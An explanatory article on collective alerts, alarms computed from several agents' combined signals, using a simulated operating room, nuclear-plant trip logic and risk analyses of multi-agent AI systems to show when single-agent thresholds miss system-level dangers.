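# System-level alarms for dangers that no single agent's threshold reveals

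## What a collective alert is

A collective alert is an alarm that a monitoring system computes from several signals taken together. It can fire even when every signal is within its own limit. Most safety alarms work on one signal at a time. For example, a bedside monitor sounds when a patient's pulse leaves a set range. Researchers have tried collective alerts in simulated operating rooms. Hospital early warning scores and recent work on groups of cooperating AI programs use similar reasoning.

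*Multi-agent model for risk prediction in surgery* (Perez, Lang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from a computer simulation. A little over three hours into the operation, the surgeon is fairly tired, with fatigue at 2.7 on a scale from 1 (slightly tired) to 5 (exhausted), and the room is fairly contaminated, with an infection level of 270. The simulator issues an alert and recommends that the surgeon take a break. In the reported runs, collective alerts of this kind fired before either fatigue or infection had reached its own limit.

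### Agents, scores and thresholds

An agent, in this setting, is any unit that a monitor watches separately and that affects the others. It may be a person, a device, a process or an AI program, and Perez and colleagues treat even the infection as an agent. At each look, when the monitor takes its readings, every agent gets a risk score, with higher scores meaning more cause for worry. An agent's individual threshold is the score at which it triggers an alarm on its own. A monitor that has only individual thresholds follows the alarm-if-any rule, which means it alerts when at least one agent has reached its threshold.

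A collective alert also needs a combined measure, a single number calculated from the scores of several agents. The collective threshold is the value of that number at which the system-level alarm fires. The combination rule is the whole procedure for turning many signals into one decision.

As an invented example, suppose a surgeon and an operating room each get a score from 0 to 10, with an individual alarm threshold of 8, and the combined measure is the sum of the two scores, with a collective threshold of 13. If both score 7, neither individual alarm fires, but the sum is 14, so the collective alert does. If the surgeon scores 9 and the room 1, the surgeon's alarm fires, but the sum is only 10, so the collective alert does not. If both score 9, the individual alarms and the collective alert all fire. A collective alert can therefore accompany individual alarms, but it adds something only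 when they are silent. Real signals can seldom be combined this easily. In the simulated operating room, fatigue ends at 5 while infection levels run into the hundreds, so the surgeon's fatigue would barely affect a plain sum, and finding a better combination rule takes some work.

An alert can be wrong, so the danger itself needs a separate name. A collective hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system that can exist even when no single agent's state appears dangerous. Statistics has a similar concept, the collective anomaly, which *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) defines as a set of observations that is anomalous as a whole even if each observation is normal in isolation. But "anomalous" only means unusual, and an unusual state can be harmless, as a fully rested team in a spotless room may be. A hazard may also be common, such as moderate fatigue in a moderately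 contaminated room.

### From observation to response

It takes five steps to get from observing the agents to acting on their behalf. First, sensors or observers record something about each agent. The monitor then turns each record into a risk score, and the combination rule merges the scores into the combined measure. The monitor compares this measure with the collective threshold and issues an alert if the measure crosses it. Finally, somebody has to respond to any alert.

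*A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) describes a widely used model of this chain, which came out of US defence research. Its lower levels clean up the raw signals and establish what each object is and how it is moving. The next level, situation assessment, relates the objects to each other, and the one above it, impact assessment, projects the situation forward to identify risks. A collective alert needs the relations found in situation assessment, whereas the lower levels can be enough for an individual alarm.

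A collective alert depends on what the scoring step passes to the combination step. Castanedo separates methods that take in features of the data and output a decision from methods that take in decisions and output a better one. If each agent's monitor forwards only a verdict, alarm or no alarm, then a look with scores of 7 and 7 and a look with scores of 0 and 0 both reach the combination step as "no, no", and no rule can treat them differently. For a collective alert to fire on the first and not on the second, the monitors have to forward the scores themselves or something equally graded.

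Deciding how to respond is also harder with a collective alert than with an individual alarm. When the surgeon's own fatigue alarm sounds, the surgeon clearly needs the rest. When fatigue and contamination together trigger the alarm, the staff could relieve the surgeon, clean the air or put off whatever can wait, and they can't tell from the combined number which to do. In Perez and colleagues' simulator, the central alert component also proposes solutions, such as the break.

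### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any alarm, individual or collective, can turn out in four ways. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 looks, 20 of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous looks | Safe looks | All looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 (misses) | 931 (correct silence) | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous looks on which the alarm fires, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The other 4 are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of safe looks on which the alarm fires, 49 of 980, or 5%. Medical papers call the detection rate sensitivity, and they usually give specificity, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate, instead of the false alarm rate itself. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that fire on dangerous looks, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

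Three in four alarms in the table are false, even with a false alarm rate of only 5%, because safe looks so outnumber dangerous ones. If 200 of the 1,000 looks were dangerous, the same alarm would produce 160 hits and 40 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 80%. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* notes that predictive values vary with how common the condition is, while sensitivity and specificity in theory do not. The theory assumes that only the condition itself affects the test result, which is doubtful in an operating room. A long operation raises fatigue scores on safe looks too, so an alarm tuned on short operations will probably have a higher false alarm rate on long ones.

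### Moving the threshold

The detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold. Suppose three dangerous looks have combined measures of 15, 13 and 9, and four safe ones have 12, 10, 7 and 4. With the threshold at 13, the alarm catches two of the three dangerous looks and never fires on a safe one. Catching the third means lowering the threshold to 9, but then the alarm also fires on two of the four safe looks. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the alarm never fires to the corner where it always does.

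The area under this curve (AUC or AUROC) is 0.5 for a measure that does no better than chance and 1 for a measure that separates danger from safety perfectly. It is the probability that a random case with the event in question gets a higher value than a random case without it (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). The seven looks above make twelve pairs of one dangerous and one safe look. The dangerous look has the higher value in ten of those pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91, on data from 894 women, for a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant.

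A high AUC does not make any particular threshold a good one. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the tumour model's probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the limit for advanced surgery. They also hold that no AUC value marks a model as useful, since AUC does not reflect how much harm a miss or a false alarm does. For collective alerts, AUC can still show whether the combined number ranks dangerous looks above safe ones more reliably than the agents' separate scores do.

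### Grouping, voting and lower limits

Several familiar devices also draw on more than one signal, and it is easy to take them for collective alerts.

Alarm grouping merges alarms that have already fired, so it cannot help when none has. Suppose a network fault cuts off half the copies of an online service from their database, and each copy raises an alert. Prometheus' *Alertmanager*, a program that handles such alerts, can send the operator one notice instead of hundreds. Security teams similarly filter, rank and correlate alerts, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) calls a "downstream task". *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) shows the need for this work, citing a finding that security centres ignore 62% of their alerts.

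*A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* also cites an argument that a group of related alerts may reveal a threat that an analyst would have missed in any single alert. If a security team lets its detectors fire on very minor oddities, and expects only certain groups of those alerts to indicate real danger, then grouping comes close to a collective alert, with the minor alerts serving as scores.

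Voting among redundant sensors is standard in nuclear plants. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes four separate channels that measure pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. A channel trips when it senses more than 2,385 pounds per square inch, and the reactor shuts down once two of the four have tripped. Other functions need two channels out of three. A single faulty channel therefore can't shut down the plant or block a necessary shutdown.

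All four channels measure the same quantity. Castanedo calls such sources redundant, and those that cover different parts of a scene complementary. The distinction affects how to interpret several moderately high readings. If four gauges all show 2,380, that is good evidence that the pressure is 2,380 and within its limit. A surgeon's reading of 7 and a room's reading of 7 don't corroborate each other in this way, because they measure different things.

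The same kind of plant does have something closer to a collective alert. Each steam generator, the vessel in which the reactor's heat boils water, has three level channels of this sort, and the NRC describes a reactor trip when two of the three indicate a water level of 21%. A second trip combines the water level with a different quantity, flow. It stops the reactor at 25%, where the level alone would not, if a signal also indicates that more steam is flowing out than feedwater is flowing in.

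Lowering every individual threshold cannot always replace a collective alert. In the invented example, a limit of 7 instead of 8 would catch the case where the surgeon and the room both score 7. It would also trigger an alarm for a surgeon who scores 7 in a spotless room, where the sum is only 7 and the collective alert does not fire. An alarm that fires when any score reaches a common limit is equivalent to a threshold on the highest score. Lowering that limit only moves the alarm along that measure's ROC curve, giving more detections and more false alarms. A combined measure has a different ROC curve, and for some dangers no setting of the individual limits can match it.

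### Which systems count as multi-agent

The term "multi-agent" has a strict and a loose sense. Perez and colleagues start from the strict one, the computer scientist Jacques Ferber's definition of agents as autonomous software entities that can perceive their environment. The surgeon, nurse and instruments in their simulation are software representations. A real surgeon is an agent only in the loose sense, as a unit that a monitor can watch separately and that affects other units.

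Vital signs fit the idea of a collective alert less well. *Risk prediction in surgery using case-based reasoning and agent-based modelization* (Perez, Lang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the simulator in which temperature and carbon dioxide level are attributes of a single patient agent, and experts set an individual alert threshold for each. These attributes don't make decisions or respond to messages. The arithmetic is the same, however, in that each of several signals has its own limit and the state of the whole may not show in any one of them. Evidence from hospital scores that add up vital signs therefore bears on collective alerts by analogy. It can show how well a combined number identifies patients in danger, but it reveals much less about agents that react to one another.

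AI programs that exchange messages are agents in the strict sense. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe agents built from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with added tools, memory and communication protocols. In their example, a personnel agent that processes new hires must coordinate with IT agents that provide access and finance agents that set up payroll. They warn that making each agent safe does not guarantee that the group is safe.

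Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reach the same view after analyzing 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, but they caution that it is easy to mistake a setting with many agents for evidence of an effect that only many agents can produce. If a finance agent misreads an account number and pays the wrong person, this is an ordinary single-agent fault even though the company has a multi-agent system, and the finance agent's own monitor should catch it.

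## Why a danger can be invisible to every single agent

A collective hazard may leave no fault in any single agent's record, unlike the finance agent's misread account number. Agents' contributions can add up past a shared limit, or moderate risks can multiply into a large one. A common cause can raise every agent's score slightly. Sometimes the danger comes from the combination of two agents' states, and sometimes one agent's error causes errors in others. Real incidents probably mix these causes, but each requires a different measurement, and a monitor built for one can miss another completely.

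### Totals against a shared limit

Two agents pay bills from one account that holds 100. Each has a personal limit of 100 and pays out 60. Both stay well within their limits, but together they overdraw the account by 20. Neither agent's record shows the problem, because either payment alone would have been fine. To detect the overdraft, a monitor has to keep a running total of both agents' payments.

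*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty AI purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000. The company that runs them limits its total daily exposure, the money it could not recover if the orders went wrong, to $250,000. On an ordinary day the agents buy at different times and the total stays within the limit. Then a supplier's price alert makes it sensible for all of them to buy at once. The per-agent checks approved every purchase in all 300 runs, yet the company exceeded its limit in every run, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With the company's limit held fixed, a fleet of ten agents stayed within it, while a fleet of a thousand reached 48 times the limit. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with computing power. Five agents may each request between 2 and 8 units from a pool of 20, so if each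 requests a modest 5, the total of 25 exceeds the pool.

The monitor has to total the money committed, because a count of orders gives a cancelled draft the same weight as a signed long-term contract that commits far more. It also has to find that total before the money is spent. Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker that halted the fleet once observed losses reached a limit. Losses stopped at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker registered them instantly, but at 2.2 times when it registered them fifty time steps late.

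### Factors that multiply

Some harms happen only when several things go wrong together, so the individual risks multiply. For example, suppose two agents each have a risk score between 0 and 1, and each agent's alarm fires at 0.8. If both score 0.7, neither alarm fires, and the product is 0.49. If one scores 0.8 and the other 0.2, an alarm fires even though the product is only 0.16, about a third as large.

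In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula that banks use for expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. Their version for an AI agent multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. If three teams each watch one factor and each tolerates a doubling, expected harm can rise eightfold without triggering an alarm.

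Those three factors describe a single AI agent, but they may also come from different agents. In an operating room, the surgeon's fatigue might raise the chance of a slip, and contamination might raise the chance that a slip leads to an infection. A monitor then needs both values for the same moment, on scales that can be meaningfully multiplied. Probabilities work if the second is the probability of infection given a slip. Two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 usually don't, because a 4 need not mean twice the risk of a 2.

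### A common cause that moves every score slightly

Suppose a monitor watches 25 agents. On safe looks, their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the individual threshold is 8. A faulty software update then raises every agent's average score to 5.6. Any one agent's chance of reaching 8 rises from about 0.1% to 0.8%, which hardly anyone would notice. Even the alarm-if-any rule, applied to all 25 agents, detects only 19% of dangerous looks, at a false alarm rate of 3%.

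The average of the 25 scores varies much less than any single score, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A rise of 0.6 is small for one agent but equals three standard deviations for the average. A threshold of 5.4 on the average detects 84% of dangerous looks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%.

For AI agents, the common cause may be the underlying model they share. Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of agents and measured the average harm per agent in the worst outcomes. Without a common shock, this average fell towards 0.3 as the fleet grew, because independent troubles largely cancelled out. With a common shock, it levelled off at about 1.3 however large the fleet. A common cause is dangerous because its effects don't cancel out across agents, and for the same reason it can be detected in a fleet-wide average.

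The monitor therefore needs scores from many agents at the same time and a baseline for their average, including how much that average normally varies. If the agents' scores also rise and fall together on safe days, the average varies more than in the example and the advantage of using it shrinks.

### Danger in the relation between two agents

Two vehicles meet on a narrow road. Each keeps to its own left half the time and to its own right the other half. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. Neither choice is a fault in itself, and each vehicle's record shows it keeping left in half of the safe observations and half of the dangerous ones. A monitor therefore has to observe which side both vehicles are keeping to at the same moment.

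Messages can cause the same kind of mismatch when two agents understand a word differently, each in the way that is normal in its own field. In an example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, an AI research body, one AI agent manages a damaged power grid and another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The announcement agent takes this to mean "repaired" and invites residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

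*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer support operation with 45 agents. The technical specialists pass 19% of cases to senior colleagues, against a baseline of 18%, and the account managers need approval in 24% of cases, against a baseline of 25%, so both teams appear normal. Yet 18% of all cases are looping between several agents, when the designers expected only 2% to need three agents. Only a record of handoffs between agents would show these loops. Similarly, *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes harmless pieces of data that reveal something sensitive once agents from different departments combine them.

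The relation can also hold between two runs of the same agent. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but the reason the user is busy must not affect which slots it offers. Suppose two weeks have the same free slots, but one busy block is an ordinary meeting in the first week and a confidential interview in the second. If the assistant offers different slots because of the interview, its offers leak information about it. Each offer is acceptable on its own, because every slot in it is free.

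Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. Every run complies with the policy on its own, so the monitor has to let every run through, including both halves of each violating pair. A monitor could instead block all messages sent after the assistant has read the reasons, but that would stop many harmless ones. None of the six guardrail systems they surveyed compares runs. Comparing runs is also hard because AI agents vary their output at random, so one differing pair of offers proves little.

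### Errors that spread

Suppose each error causes k further errors on average. One original error then leads to k errors in the first round, k² in the second, and so on. As long as this branching number k is below 1, the expected total, including the original error, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 errors when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. The same increase in k adds more errors when k is already high. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 errors to the total, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10. Once k reaches 1, the total has no finite limit, and in practice errors can keep spreading until there are no more agents to affect or somebody stops them.

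*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the theory of branching processes to groups of AI agents. It defines k as the average number of secondary failures per failure and recommends that designers keep k below 1 even under the worst load. It also expresses a group's risk as the sum of its members' own risks, a term for each interacting pair, and terms for larger combinations. Testing agents one at a time measures only the members' own risks.

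A supply-chain example from the Gradient Institute shows how little evidence of a danger each agent's record may contain. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake. The other three worked competently from the wrong number, so a monitor that checks whether each agent did its job properly would pass them.

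To estimate k, a monitor must record which error led to which, or at least which agents use each other's output. Telukunta and colleagues suggest replaying real traffic through the whole network and tracking how long the chains of errors get. A few very long chains can be a sign that k is nearing 1, even while the average length still looks normal.

Nagaraj and Lee derive the same 1/(1 − k) growth from a model in which each harmful event raises the rate of further ones. If all agents affect each other equally, cutting links to split the fleet into m isolated groups divides k by m. A fleet with k = 1.5, which has no finite expected total of errors, becomes two groups with k = 0.75 and an expected total of 4 errors for each original one. For less regular networks, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses the spectral radius of the communication graph, which measures how strongly the links can amplify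 an error. The spectral radius equals d if every agent exchanges messages with exactly d others.

### The best that a local monitor can do

Better software cannot always rescue a local monitor, meaning one that receives the signals of a single agent. Let P be the probability distribution of that agent's signals on safe looks, and Q their distribution on dangerous looks. For any set S of possible signals, P(S) is the probability that a safe look produces a signal in S, and Q(S) is the same probability for a dangerous look. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between these two probabilities that any set can give:

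TV(P, Q) = max over S of |Q(S) − P(S)|

Now take any local monitor, and let S be the set of signals on which it raises the alarm. Its detection rate is Q(S) and its false alarm rate is P(S), so

detection rate − false alarm rate = Q(S) − P(S) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The proof assumes nothing about how the monitor works, so it applies both to a simple threshold and to an advanced AI model reading the agent's signals. In the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*, Tulsiani (2025) states the result in terms of errors: the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 minus the distance. Tulsiani also shows that a monitor can reach this bound by raising the alarm whenever the signal is at least as probable under danger as under safety.

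For one of the 25 agents with the faulty update, the distance is about 0.24. The best individual threshold is 5.3, which gives a detection rate of 62% and a false alarm rate of 38%. No other analysis of a single score from that agent can widen the gap between these rates. Watching the agent for longer could widen it, because many slightly raised scores in a row are stronger evidence than one.

For the two vehicles the distance is zero, so a local monitor's detection rate always equals its false alarm rate. An alarm on mode A catches half of the dangerous looks and fires on half of the safe ones, which is no better than a coin toss. If the modes change independently from one look to the next, watching a single vehicle for a year doesn't help either, since each sequence of modes is as probable on a safe road as on a dangerous one. The distance rises above zero only if the record includes something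 about the other vehicle, such as a radio message, and then the monitor is no longer observing one agent alone.

The bound applies to each local monitor separately, and the alarm-if-any rule can do slightly better by combining their outputs. If both vehicles' monitors raise the alarm on mode A, at least one fires on every dangerous look and on half of the safe ones. But detecting dangers this way always produces many false alarms. When the distance is zero, each monitor fires equally often on safe and dangerous looks, and no single monitor fires on safe looks more often than the group does. The detection rate of n monitors therefore cannot exceed n times their joint false alarm rate. For example, two monitors that together produce false alarms on 1% of safe looks will detect at most 2% of the dangers.

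### Are the individual thresholds simply too high?

Limits of 50 instead of 100 would stop the two payers from spending 60 each. This raises the question of whether collective hazards arise only because individual thresholds are badly chosen.

If we plot two agents' scores on separate axes, the states in which both stay under their limits form a rectangle. With more agents, they form a box. The alarm-if-any rule is silent inside the box and fires outside it, so it makes no mistakes only if the box matches the safe region exactly. If the safe region isn't a box, every choice of limits leaves some dangerous states inside the box or some safe states outside it.

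With the shared account, the safe pairs of payments, those that add up to 100 or less, form a triangle. Limits of 50 and 50 give the largest box that fits inside it, and that box covers only half of the triangle. If one agent paid 60 and the other paid 10, an alarm would go off even though the total of 70 is safe. The share covered shrinks as agents join, and with five agents the largest safe box covers less than 4% of the safe combinations. In Mohammadi's simulation, splitting the $250,000 limit equally would give each agent $5,000. A typical order of about $15,000 counts as $7,800 of exposure under the simulation's cautious estimate, so equal shares would block purchases that are harmless on most days.

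Engineers who monitor production quality know this problem well. ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, warns that keeping a separate chart for each characteristic of a product can mislead when the characteristics are highly correlated. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with 20 batches measured on two characteristics that normally rise and fall together. Batches 10 and 20 pass both separate charts but lie outside the ellipse that encloses the normal combinations, because their values don't follow that pattern. Tightening the separate limits enough to exclude them would presumably also reject ordinary batches with similar individual values. Engineers who use many charts often widen the limits to reduce false alarms, which makes mismatched batches even easier to miss.

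No useful box exists for the two vehicles. If mode A is 1 and mode B is 0, the safe states are the opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, and any box that contains both also contains the two dangerous corners. This kind of diagram can't represent spreading errors, because its axes show each agent's current state, while k depends on the links between agents.

Lowering the individual thresholds helps against a common cause. If the monitor of the 25 agents lowers every threshold from 8 to 7.1, the alarm-if-any rule detects 82% of dangerous looks instead of 19%, nearly as many as the threshold on the average. But its false alarm rate rises from 3% to 36%, compared with 2% for the threshold on the average.

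Local limits can still save work as a first filter. Sharfman, Schuster and Keren (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Monitoring Threshold Functions over Distributed Data Streams*, give each computer in a network a constraint on its own data. They choose the constraints so that the joint measure cannot have crossed its threshold while all of them hold. When one fails, the computers exchange data and recalculate the joint measure. A local breach triggers this check rather than an alarm, so a false positive adds only some communication.

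### What a simple sum can reveal

When the danger is that the agents' combined use exceeds a shared limit, the sum of their scores is the right measure, provided the scores measure what the agents use up. The sum also works when the danger has a common cause, because the sum of 25 scores is 25 times their average.

When factors multiply, adding the scores detects the danger only partly. Two scores with a product of at least 0.49 always add up to at least 1.4, so a collective threshold of 1.4 catches all of these states. However, it also fires on scores of 1.0 and 0.4, whose product is only 0.40. With more factors, ranking states by their sum can go badly wrong. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher sum than three scores of 0.6, but less than half the product. Adding the logarithms of the scores avoids this, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

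Sums work poorly as alarms when the danger depends on how the agents' states relate to each other. The two vehicles' modes add up to 1 on every dangerous look and to 0 or 2 on safe ones. An alarm that fires at 1 or more also fires on half of the safe looks, and an alarm that fires only at 2 misses every collision. The absolute difference between the modes perfectly separates dangerous looks from safe ones.

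Sharfman and colleagues give an example from spam filtering in which adding up the local scores reveals nothing. Two mail servers each calculate how much a certain word helps to identify spam. On one server every message contains the word and is spam, and on the other no message contains it and none is spam. The word can't distinguish between messages on either server, so it scores 0 on both. In the pooled mail, it separates spam from the rest perfectly and scores 1. The servers have to share their message counts to find this out, because the pooled score can't be calculated from the two local scores.

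A sum includes errors caused by other errors, but doesn't distinguish them from original ones. Five original errors an hour with k = 0.5 produce ten errors an hour in total, and so does one original error an hour with k = 0.9. If k then rises by 10% in each system, the first goes to about 11 errors an hour and the second to 100. A monitor has to measure the spread itself to tell the two systems apart before that happens. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) shows that tests of individual agents can help with this if they measure how each agent responds to errors. It combines those responses with the structure of the workflow, and the resulting predictions capture how strongly errors spread in different systems relative to one another.

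## Collective alerts in a simulated operating room

Building a collective alert requires deciding which combinations of signals are dangerous. Perez and colleagues took up this problem for surgery in 2020, arguing that a safe operation depends on both collective and individual alerts. Their 2021 follow-up, written with the surgeon Frédéric Auber, cites a study of 5,365 operations that recorded 188 adverse events and attributed 56.4% of them to human error. In their simulator, collective alerts fired before individual ones, but the published results contain little evidence on whether such alerts are usually right.

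### The simulated room

The 2020 simulator has five types of agent: staff, equipment, infection, the patient and an Alert agent. There is one patient and one Alert agent, but there can be many agents of each other type. The programmers gave each agent beliefs, desires and intentions, a common design for software agents. A staff agent's intention is to operate on the patient safely, for example, and its beliefs are the measurements it uses to make decisions. Time advances in cycles of 30 seconds.

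Fatigue follows an exponential curve,

f(t) = a·e^(kt)

where a is the fatigue at the start, k sets how fast it grows and t is the time. Suppose a surgeon starts at 1 and reaches 2.7 after 400 cycles, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. On this curve, going from 1 to 2 takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes, but going from 4 to 5 takes only 45 minutes. Perez and colleagues chose the exponential because fatigue grows continuously and not in a straight line. The user sets a and k, and the team left measurements of real fatigue for a later phase.

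The infection model starts with 495 healthy particles and 5 contaminated ones, which move at random through the room. Contamination spreads when particles overlap, and resistant particles can reverse it. The medical team proposed the starting ratio of about 1% because about 1% of operations lead to a wound infection. But an infection in 1% of patients doesn't imply that 1% of the particles in the room are contaminated.

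The Alert agent watches all the others. It gathers their individual thresholds, manages the collective alert level and proposes remedies.

### A map of dangerous combinations

Perez and colleagues' first combination rule maps fatigue and infection onto a grid, with one variable on each axis and a level of criticality assigned to each cell. At each check, the rule finds the cell that matches the two current values and returns its level. With three variables, the grid becomes a volume divided into blocks.

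The cells of a grid can form a region of any shape, while individual thresholds can only mark off a rectangle of safe states. For example, a fatigue level of 3 could be acceptable in a clean room and critical in a contaminated one. The rule also works for variables on very different scales because it never adds them up.

But somebody has to mark all the cells. If each variable has ten levels, two variables need 100 cells, three need 1,000 and seven need 10 million. Seven variables also form 120 possible groups of two or more, and each group could have its own dangerous combinations. Perez and colleagues concluded that a library of thresholds would work only for a small, unchanging set of agents, and turned to a method that learns from examples.

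### Borrowing the verdict on a similar case

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar one that already has a solution. In the simulator, a case describes the room at one moment through one or more entries, each with an agent, an attribute, a value and a time. The case also contains a verdict and a recommendation. One stored case records a nurse with fatigue of 1.5 at cycle 1,200 and gives the verdict "normal".

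When the program receives a new state, it searches the stored cases with the same number of entries and retrieves the nearest one. It reuses that case's verdict, adapting it if the agents differ. Experts can correct the result before the program adds it to the case base. The simulations supply the cases, one batch every 100 cycles, so nobody has to fill in a grid.

The program measures how far apart two cases are with the formula

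distance = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ √[ Σₖ (1 − rᵢⱼₖ)² ]

Here n is the number of entries in each case. The formula compares every entry i of the new case with every entry j of the stored one, on all four items k. For each item, r is the smaller number divided by the larger, so r is 1 when they are equal. Agents and attributes also get numerical codes so that the formula can compare them, as Perez (2021) explains in *Prédiction de l'évolution d'un système complexe dans un contexte non déterministe*, a doctoral thesis on the simulator. The surgeon and nurse share a code because both are staff.

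Ratios allow all the variables to be compared on the same scale. Fatigue levels of 2.5 and 2.7 have a ratio of 0.93, and infection levels of 270 and 280 have a ratio of 0.96. Both pairs count as close, although the infection levels differ by 10 and the fatigue levels by only 0.2.

The printed example from 2020 concerns the surgeon with fatigue of 2.7 in a room with an infection level of 270.

| | First entry | Second entry | Cycle | Distance | Verdict |
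|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state | surgeon, fatigue 2.7 | infection 270 | 400 | | |
| Case 35 | nurse, fatigue 2.5 | infection 280 | 300 | 1.018 | alert, staff break |
| Case 8 | scalpel, fatigue 0.9 | nurse, fatigue 2.1 | 1,200 | 1.482 | normal |

Case 35 is the nearest, and its distance of 1.018 is under the cut-off of 1.2. Perez and colleagues chose this cut-off because they found the two states truly similar in 95% of the cases at or below it. The program therefore reuses the alert from case 35. It replaces the nurse with the surgeon, since both are staff, and recommends that the surgeon take a break.

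A distance of 1.018 is hard to interpret because the formula also compares fatigue with infection. Even an exact copy of the new state would be at a distance of about 0.5 or more, where the largest possible distance is 2. The two like-for-like comparisons would give 0, but each of the two cross-comparisons, 2.7 against 270, would give at least 0.99, and the formula averages all four. Case 35 is therefore a closer match than its distance suggests, since most of that distance comes from comparing fatigue with infection.

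Elapsed time also has a surprisingly large effect. Cycles 300 and 400 have a ratio of 0.75, so the gap in time counts more than three times as much as the gap in fatigue. A room in the same condition two hours earlier might not match.

The alert also depends on the verdict stored with case 35. The simulator produced that verdict, and experts could adjust it. The example includes no evidence that the surgeon in the new state was going to make a mistake.

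### Which alarm fires first

For the 2020 results, Perez and colleagues ran 100 simulations combining fatigue and infection and plotted 25 of them for clarity. Each plotted point shows the cycle at which the collective alert fired. They report that the individual thresholds had not been reached by then, and that the results varied little, with a standard deviation below 0.5.

A simulator can have two kinds of individual limit, one for an alert and a higher one for an actual failure. In the 2020 runs that raised collective alerts, the agents had not reached even the alert limit. The user sets alert thresholds for fatigue and infection, and Perez, Lang and colleagues write in *Modèle multi-agents pour la prédiction des risques en chirurgie*, the French version of the paper, that the collective alerts fire although the thresholds are not reached individually. These are therefore collective alerts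 in the full sense, since no individual alarm has gone off.

Collective alerts that fire before any individual alert are easy to produce, however, because the user also sets the collective threshold, and a low enough threshold will always be crossed first. It applies to a combined risk value that the team describes only as a calculation involving all the risks. For example, if a surgeon and a room each have an individual threshold of 8 and their scores climb from 0 at the same rate, an alarm set to fire when the sum reaches 5 will go off when each score is only 2.5. That alarm would also go off in nearly every safe operation.

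The small variation between runs is also to be expected, because fatigue follows a fixed curve and runs with the same settings should raise the alert at about the same time. Showing that the timing was useful would have required comparing patient outcomes in runs with and without the alert.

### Working backwards from a failure

The 2021 version adds the patient's vital signs, which change at random in steps set by experts, and decides more systematically which states deserve an alert. Experts give each attribute a failure limit, such as 40 degrees for temperature. When the simulation reaches a failure, the program labels the states just before it as alerts, giving the last one the highest level. When a later state resembles one of the labeled states, it also triggers an alert. These "calculated thresholds" come from earlier runs, whereas users enter the "predefined thresholds" at the start.

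Perez and colleagues tried four ways to measure similarity and used a decision tree to rank them. The complexity-invariant distance, which corrects an ordinary distance for how sharply the values jump from one attribute to the next, ranked highest. In a test of four cases, it labeled all four correctly, while the ratio formula labeled three correctly. They then compared the complexity-invariant distance with predefined thresholds over the period before one failure.

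| Case | True status | Calculated thresholds | Predefined thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2049 | normal | normal | normal |
| 2050 | alert, two steps before failure | alert | normal |
| 2051 | alert, one step before failure | alert | normal |
| 2052 | failure | | |

The system warns two steps ahead with the calculated thresholds but gives no warning with the predefined ones. If the program stores a case at every 60-second cycle, as the paper describes, the staff would have two minutes to react. But in another of the paper's tables, consecutive cases are five cycles apart, which would give the staff ten minutes.

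This is only one failure, so it can't give a detection rate. It is also unclear what the calculated thresholds were compared with. Perez and colleagues describe the predefined thresholds as single ones, but they attribute those thresholds' poor performance to the difficulty of setting combined thresholds in advance.

A bigger problem is that, in the examples printed, the states labelled as alerts are the last moments before a single attribute fails. The paper prints one failure in detail, and there only the patient's blood pressure has crossed its limit, while the other attributes are normal. In a similar example in the thesis, only fatigue has crossed its limit. A slightly lower limit on that one attribute, or a linear trend fitted to its recent values, might have given the same warning, but neither work reports a comparison with these simpler methods.

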